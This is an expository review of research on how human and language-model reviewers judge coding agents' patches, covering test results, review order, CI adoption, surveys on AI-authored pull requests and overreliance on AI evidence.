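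Guo and colleagues tested how much independent results help a reviewer judge a patch. All six reviewers were language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. The study used 411 agent runs that the researchers had labeled by running the projects' official tests. A group of 213 runs, 154 by GPT-5.4 and 59 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, included both defective and acceptable patches. The other 198 runs contained only correct patches and submissions that changed nothing.

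Each reviewer could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain". Two rates describe the results:

catch rate = (defective patches rejected) / (all defective patches)

over-rejection = (acceptable patches rejected) / (all acceptable patches)

Evaluating a reviewer requires both the catch rate and the over-rejection rate, because a reviewer that rejects every change has a perfect catch rate of 1 but also an over-rejection rate of 1. "Uncertain" answers count in the denominators, so they lower both rates.

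Reviewers did poorly when they relied on the agent's own material. Given only the task and the patch, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine omissions in a small set that the researchers used for design, and GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of 27%. Even with the full log of the agent's work added, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions.

For the next kind of evidence, software sorted the changed code, matched it to the requirements and listed possible gaps and risks, but nothing checked these notes. For the Django patch, they included a warning that testing membership in a tuple of booleans "can be surprising for 0/1", and Llama rejected the patch in all five votes. But similar warnings appeared beside good patches, and Llama rejected about three quarters of those too. The notes increased both the share of bad patches caught and the share of good patches rejected.

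Finally, the reviewers received the results of the official tests. The table covers 122 GPT-5.4 runs that the researchers had not used for design, with 90 defective and 32 acceptable patches:

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (32B) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
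| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both rates improved for five of the six. These figures are an upper bound, because a reviewer of a new pull request has no official tests. The same tests also decided which patches counted as defective, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by repeating the result it had been shown, yet some did not. In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues examined 198 cases in which Qwen-2.5-72B had wrongly rejected a good patch. In 173 of them, the model's reason contradicted the evidence it cited, for example by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line that recorded a pass. Where a test result is decisive, software should act on it directly.

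The researchers also built a version that works without official tests. It takes these steps, stopping as soon as it reaches a decision:

1. It rejects a submission that changes nothing.
2. It rejects a patch that introduces an error static analysis can detect, such as an undefined name.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test, which the system keeps only if it fails on the old version because the requested behavior is missing. The system then accepts the patch if the test passes on the new version and rejects it if the test fails.
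4. If there is no usable test, Llama-3.1-8B reviews the patch.

On 121 of the GPT-5.4 runs, this system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. On the Gemini runs, the rates were 80% and 67%. Too few patches got a usable test, and 85 of the 121 went to Llama in the last step. Llama made most of the false rejections, 19 of 21 in the GPT-5.4 set.

The existing tests were also weak. When a test failed on the new version, the patch was defective 82% of the time, and when one passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. About 70% of all patches that changed anything were defective. If the patches with usable tests were typical, a failure raised the chance of a defect only from about 70% to 82%, and a pass did not change the chance of a correct patch, which was about 30%. Guo and colleagues nevertheless regard a failure as strong evidence and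 a pass as weak evidence. The 82% and 30% figures rest on at most 22 patches.

This system's test generator had seen the agent's patch, so its tests were not fully independent. On the design set, the researchers found no test that favored the agent's patch over the correct one, and tests written without the patch did worse. The larger problem was tests that checked for too much or too little. For one Django issue, the generated test failed on the old version and passed on the agent's patch, but it covered only part of the required behavior, so the system accepted the defective patch.

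## How reviewers use the evidence

Most of the model reviewers in Guo and colleagues' experiment were better at judging patches when they had official test results. People might benefit in the same way, or they might see that the tests passed and stop reading. Few studies address this directly. Most research on human reviewers covers related questions, such as the order in which they read a change or what they say would convince them to approve it.

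### Reading the tests before the code

Some developers read the tests in a pull request before the production code because they think the tests show what the change is supposed to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on whether this order helps reviewers find faults.

Volunteers reviewed one or two changes to a small Java project in a browser tool with a side-by-side diff like GitHub's. Between them, the changes contained nine bugs and five maintainability issues, most of which the researchers had planted. A typical bug was a wrong boundary check, and a typical maintainability issue was a badly named variable. The tool assigned each review at random to one of three conditions:

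- **Tests first:** the reviewer had to review both kinds of code, and the tool opened on the tests.
- **Production code first:** the reviewer had to review both, and the tool opened on the production code.
- **Production code only:** the tool never showed the tests.

Reviewers who had both kinds of code could switch between them as often as they liked. Of the 232 people who opened the experiment, 92 completed a valid review, and most of these worked as developers. (The paper's own counts differ. Its text gives 154 reviews, but its breakdown by condition adds up to 182.)

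| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Bugs in test code | 0.40 | 0.17 | not shown |
| Maintainability issues in test code | 0.18 | 0.13 | not shown |
| Review time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who read the tests first found more of the bugs in the tests and fewer of the maintainability issues in the production code, and both differences were statistically significant. After adjusting for experience, review time and which change the person reviewed, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding a test bug were more than three times as high with tests first. Two outside developers rated the reviewers' comments without knowing which condition each reviewer was in, and saw no difference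 in quality.

The order of review seems to have shifted reviewers' attention without increasing it. A likely reason is that reviewers are more tired when they reach the part they review second. One developer in a follow-up survey said, "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get".

Participants were shown test code but no test results or coverage, so the experiment cannot show whether a pass or a failure helps a reviewer. It does provide evidence against the idea that tests explain a change well enough to expose its faults, because reviewers who never saw a test found as many production bugs as those who read the tests first. In every condition, reviewers missed at least two thirds of the production bugs, but they were working alone on unfamiliar code, and the changes had far more faults than usual.

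For agent patches, finding more test bugs by reviewing the tests first may be worth finding fewer problems elsewhere. The agent's delivery test has such a bug, because it wrongly expects no fee at exactly 50 euros. A reviewer who starts with the tests is more likely to study that line and compare it with the request.

Reading tests first can also mislead reviewers. In the follow-up survey of 103 developers, 18 said the main advantage of starting with tests is a short overview of what the code should do, and six said they choose the tests first when they don't know the code well. If the agent misunderstood the request, a reviewer who relies on the test it delivered for that overview will learn the same misunderstanding. Reading the request before the tests or the production code avoids this.

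Only 18% of the developers surveyed always or almost always started a review with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Many saw production code as more important. Others (35% of those who don't start with tests) followed the order in which their review tool lists the files. A tool could therefore change reading habits by listing test files first.

### Comments on tests after projects adopt GitHub Actions

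If a passing check makes people less careful with tests, the effect might show when a project starts to automate its checks. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six large open-source projects, including Pandas, Spark and VS Code. GitHub Actions is the CI service that GitHub introduced in 2019. The study repeats and extends a 2018 analysis of reviews on Gerrit, a review platform with stricter rules, which found that reviewers discuss test files much less than production files.

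Reviewers on GitHub also favor production code over test code, though less strongly. In pull requests that changed both, they commented on 35.9% of the production files and 26.7% of the test files. About three quarters of reviewers made their first comment on a production file.

Sun and colleagues looked for an effect of GitHub Actions on the ratio between the odds that a production file gets a comment and the odds that a test file gets one. They compared the twelve months before each project added its first GitHub Actions configuration file with the twelve months after, leaving out 15 days on either side of that date. They fitted a trend to each period and tested for a sudden jump at the date of adoption.

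Across all six projects, this ratio did not jump significantly (p = 0.537). VS Code was an outlier because only 236 of the 24,796 review comments in its history were on test files. Without VS Code, the ratio rose by about 39% at adoption (p = 0.007), and the trend afterward did not change. The increase is fragile evidence because it appears only after dropping one of the six projects, though there are good reasons to treat VS Code separately.

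Results were also mixed across individual projects. In Pandas and Spark, the typical share of changed test files that received a comment fell as soon as GitHub Actions was introduced, and in Spark it kept falling. In VS Code, TensorFlow and Flink, the share was at or near zero both before and after, so it had little room to fall.

The researchers also read 385 comments on test files from each period and sorted them by topic. Comments suggesting improvements to a test fell from about 217 to 205, and comments pointing out a defect fell from about 28 to 14. Because both samples were the same size, these counts reflect each topic's share of the comments, not how much reviewers commented overall. The overall mix of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184), and the drop in defect comments could easily be due to chance because the counts are so small.

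Sun and colleagues suggest that automation displaced human attention to tests. Their design can show that a change coincided with adoption and was not just the continuation of an earlier trend. It cannot show that adoption caused the change, for several reasons:

- The study has no comparison group of similar projects that did not adopt the service at that time.
- Thousands of projects moved to GitHub Actions from an older CI service such as Travis CI. The period before adoption may therefore have had automated tests too.
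- Pandas and Spark both adopted the service in the second half of 2019, so their later figures include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. That could have affected Spark's continuing decline, though not a jump in August 2019.
- Reviewers can read a test carefully and say nothing about it.

Even if the drop in comments were proven, it would not necessarily be bad. Sun and colleagues counted a comment as a defect comment if, for instance, the reviewer feared that a test would fail when run. CI now shows whether it does, so reviewers no longer need to raise that concern. They still need to comment on tests that pass but expect the wrong result, and the study did not count those comments separately.

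### What reviewers say would satisfy them

All of these projects' adoption dates fall before agents became common contributors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of current attitudes among 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI. Each person answered the same questions once about human-authored pull requests and once about AI-authored ones.

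| Respondents who chose this answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| What most often suffices for approval: tests covering the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| What most often suffices for approval: reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If one part remains uncertain: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If one part remains uncertain: block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
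| To check complicated logic: run or inspect the tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| To check complicated logic: rewrite part of it themselves | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The first and fifth rows are compatible because a test can help a reviewer investigate a patch without being enough to approve it. Respondents said they look at the tests of AI-authored changes more often but treat them as decisive less often. When asked what makes these pull requests harder to approve, 158 people described a difficulty, and 25 of them mentioned weak or misleading tests and descriptions. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

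About half of the respondents gave the same approval criterion for human and AI changes. Most of the others switched to their own reasoning for AI changes. Forty-four respondents named tests for human changes and their own reasoning for AI changes, while six did the reverse.

Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found the same reluctance when CI had passed. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept a passing change without further explanation, for eight types of change. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The gap was smallest for added tests, where 81 rated the AI-written version lower and 39 rated it higher.

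This caution is reasonable because an agent's tests can repeat the errors in its code. But reasoning through critical cases is not clearly a stronger check. Spadini and colleagues' participants could rely only on reading and reasoning, and they missed most of the bugs. A reviewer who discounts a weak test may be no better off relying on a weak reading of the code instead.

These habits are also self-reported, as nobody watched the 239 respondents review code. Asking people the same question about a human and then about an AI encourages them to give different answers, and "I think through the critical cases" sounds more responsible than "I look for the green check". The researchers acknowledge that the answers reflect reported judgments, not the effect of authorship on reviewers' behavior.

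Experiments on actual decisions show smaller effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some saw it labeled as human-written and others as AI-written. The label made no statistically detectable difference, but developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted changes labeled as machine-written slightly less often.

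These results are compatible with the surveys, because reviewing one short, labeled revision differs from reviewing an agent's large pull request when nobody can answer questions about it. Singh's result suggests that difficulty may affect reviewers' accuracy more than suspicion does. If so, evidence that makes a patch easier to understand could help reviewers more than a warning that an AI wrote it.

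### How well people judge a patch

In a study summarized by Wu and colleagues, Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from research on automatic program repair. Five developers judged each patch independently. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%), and at least one disagreed on the other 71.

To interpret this figure, suppose that each developer independently reaches the usual verdict on a patch with probability *q*. Five developers then all agree with probability *q*⁵ + (1 − *q*)⁵, which is 0.624 when *q* is about 0.91. On this assumption, a single reviewer would depart from the usual verdict on about one patch in eleven. Real patches differ in difficulty, so the dissent is probably concentrated on the harder ones, where the verdict would depend much more on who did the review.

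The study measures agreement, and five people can agree because they have all missed the same fault. Another result in Wu and colleagues' audit shows that this kind of error happens. Researchers ran randomly generated tests on 257 patches that earlier work had labelled "correct", using the developers' own fixes to determine the expected results. The tests flagged 16 patches. People had to inspect all 16 to establish that ten were wrongly labelled and six were false alarms. The earlier assessments had therefore missed at least ten faults.

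Maintainers' decisions vary too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, though they were also judging code quality. A project that treats a single approval as proof that a patch works is therefore relying on a check whose error rate it has probably never measured.

### When checking takes effort

Reviewers of agent patches can check a patch or just accept it. Researchers have studied this choice in other settings where people receive answers from an AI. They call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

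*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output themselves takes a lot of effort. It also cites experiments in which explanations raised reliance whether or not the AI was right. This makes sense, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer reads much like one of a right answer, and reading it does not make the answer easier to check.

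*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) summarizes a review by Fok and Weld (2024) of research on AI explanations. Fok and Weld concluded that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI together do better than either alone, unless the explanation helped the person verify the answer. The review covers many kinds of task, so it does not establish what would help in code review.

To check the agent's closing message about the Django patch, a reviewer has to work out how Python compares 1 with `True`. A line reporting that `isnull=1` returns the same articles on the old and new versions makes checking faster, because the reviewer can compare it with the ticket in seconds.

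An experiment with programmers supports the idea that information about a program's behavior should be easy to get. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compared people who had live programming, an editor feature that shows the values in a program as it runs, with people who did not. Participants had to choose and correct code suggested by an AI. Three of them unknowingly submitted wrong solutions after inspecting too little of the code's runtime behavior, and one of the three never ran the code. One suggestion included a misleading comment, which said that the code broke ties alphabetically when it did not.

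Three other people had the opposite problem and did not use suggestions they could have relied on. None of them had live programming, and they struggled when they tried to look at values while the program ran. These cases illustrate how mistakes arise, but they involve too few people to measure how often.

Tests can also make checking code less tiring. Participants in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), who used a tool that shows tests alongside AI-written code, reported less mental effort when they evaluated the code. This was probably partly because the tool also discards some suggestions, which left them fewer to evaluate. The lower effort does not necessarily mean that they evaluated the code better.

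Giving reviewers extra material can also add work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in a company's review system in which reviewers of some changes saw patches that an AI had written in response to their comments. Their reviews took longer, apparently because they felt obliged to check the patches before approving the change. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches by default, so that reviewers saw them only if they clicked.

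People may skip a check even when it is easy to do. Jarmak describes an experiment by Buçinca and others, with 199 participants, that tried to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's answers. Participants had to stop and think when making a decision, for example by giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. Unlike explanations, this reduced overreliance, though it did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective versions least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

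Jarmak suggests that code reviewers name the failure they expect before the tool shows them the test results. For the delivery patch, a reviewer might write "a 50-euro order should still have a 5-euro delivery fee" and then notice that the agent's test expects 0. Nobody seems to have tried this on agent patches. Reviewers with a long queue may start typing anything just to see the results.

### Evidence as help and as a substitute for reading

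As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people agent patches to review and randomly varied the evidence shown beside them. Kamalı and colleagues called in 2026 for controlled experiments that measure whether reviewers verify what an AI tells them. Rahman and colleagues propose almost exactly the missing study, which would compare reviewers who get only a label with reviewers who get a package of evidence, and measure how many defects they find, how long they take and how much they rely on generated tests.

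Some studies come close to testing whether this evidence helps reviewers find faults in agents' code. In Google's randomized trial of coverage, reviewers spent less time when they could see it, but the trial did not count missed faults. Reviewers could have saved that time by no longer hunting for tests or by no longer reading the code. Hanam and colleagues' small trials of impact analysis did count faults, but in human-written code.

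*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined whether people working with a coding agent kept checking a feature after it passed a set of hidden checks. Participants needed a pass before they could hand in the feature, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Because everyone had to get a pass, the study does not compare people who see one with people who don't.

Researchers have run randomized comparisons with AI models as reviewers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), adding the coding agent's closing message to a patch changed how often three models accepted wrong patches by less than 1.5 percentage points on average. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Fan, 2026), review agents found 4 to 7 percentage points more of the known problems when given various condensed views of how the coding agent had worked than with the diff alone. Models don't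 get tired or hurry to clear a queue, so both results are weak evidence about human reviewers.

The argument that evidence helps reviewers starts from how badly they do without it. They miss most planted bugs when they only read the code, and they disagree about hard patches. A test result or a behavioral difference gives them a fact they would otherwise have to work out themselves, and it helps them decide where to look. For example, a reviewer who learns that no test ran the error-handling code can spend time there. Surveys suggest that reviewers are already wary of agents' tests, and the trial of AI-written patches suggests that they check what they see.

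The opposing argument is that a green check gives reviewers a reason to stop checking. Jarmak argues that it can speed up approval even when the risk lies in something the tests did not cover. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists twelve ways in which engineers may trust AI testing tools too much, such as treating logs or coverage as sufficient without asking whether they are relevant. The list is based on argument, not data. The result would be false assurance, meaning more confidence in a patch than the evidence justifies. This would be most likely when reviewers are short of time or when patches are long and take the most effort to check.

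A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Take the earlier invented example of 100 patches, 40 of them wrong, and suppose that a careful reader catches 30% of the wrong ones. That is about the share of production bugs that Spadini and colleagues' participants found, though finding a bug and rejecting a patch are not quite the same. Suppose also that the project discards every patch that fails its tests. The table gives the number of wrong patches that the project merges:

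| Reviewer's behavior | No tests | Strong tests (30% of wrong patches pass) | Weak tests (86% of wrong patches pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and catches 30% | 28 | 8 | 24 |
| Reads half as well and catches 15% | 34 | 10 | 29 |
| Approves everything that gets this far | 40 | 12 | 34 |

The 86% corresponds to tests that models wrote after their own faulty code in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, which kept only hard faults.

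With strong tests, a reviewer who approves every patch that passes merges 12 wrong ones, fewer than half of the 28 that a careful reader would merge without any tests. Replacing some reading with strong tests is therefore worthwhile. With weak tests, a reviewer who reads half as well as the careful reader merges 29, one more than the careful reader without tests. The agent's own tests count as weak when they repeat the code's mistakes.

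Most of the benefit in the strong column comes from discarding the patches that fail, which a project can do without showing anyone the results. Showing the results to the reviewer helps if the details help find the remaining wrong patches, and does harm if the reviewer becomes less careful. A careful reviewer lets through only four fewer wrong patches than an absent one when the tests are strong, but ten fewer when they are weak.

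An experiment to test whether evidence helps reviewers or replaces reading the code would have to concentrate on patches that pass their tests but are still wrong. If evidence helps, reviewers who see the test results and coverage should reject more of these patches than reviewers who see only the diff. If it replaces reading, they should reject fewer. The experiment would also need correct patches with a misleading failure, such as one from a flaky test, because reviewers who trust the evidence too much will reject those.
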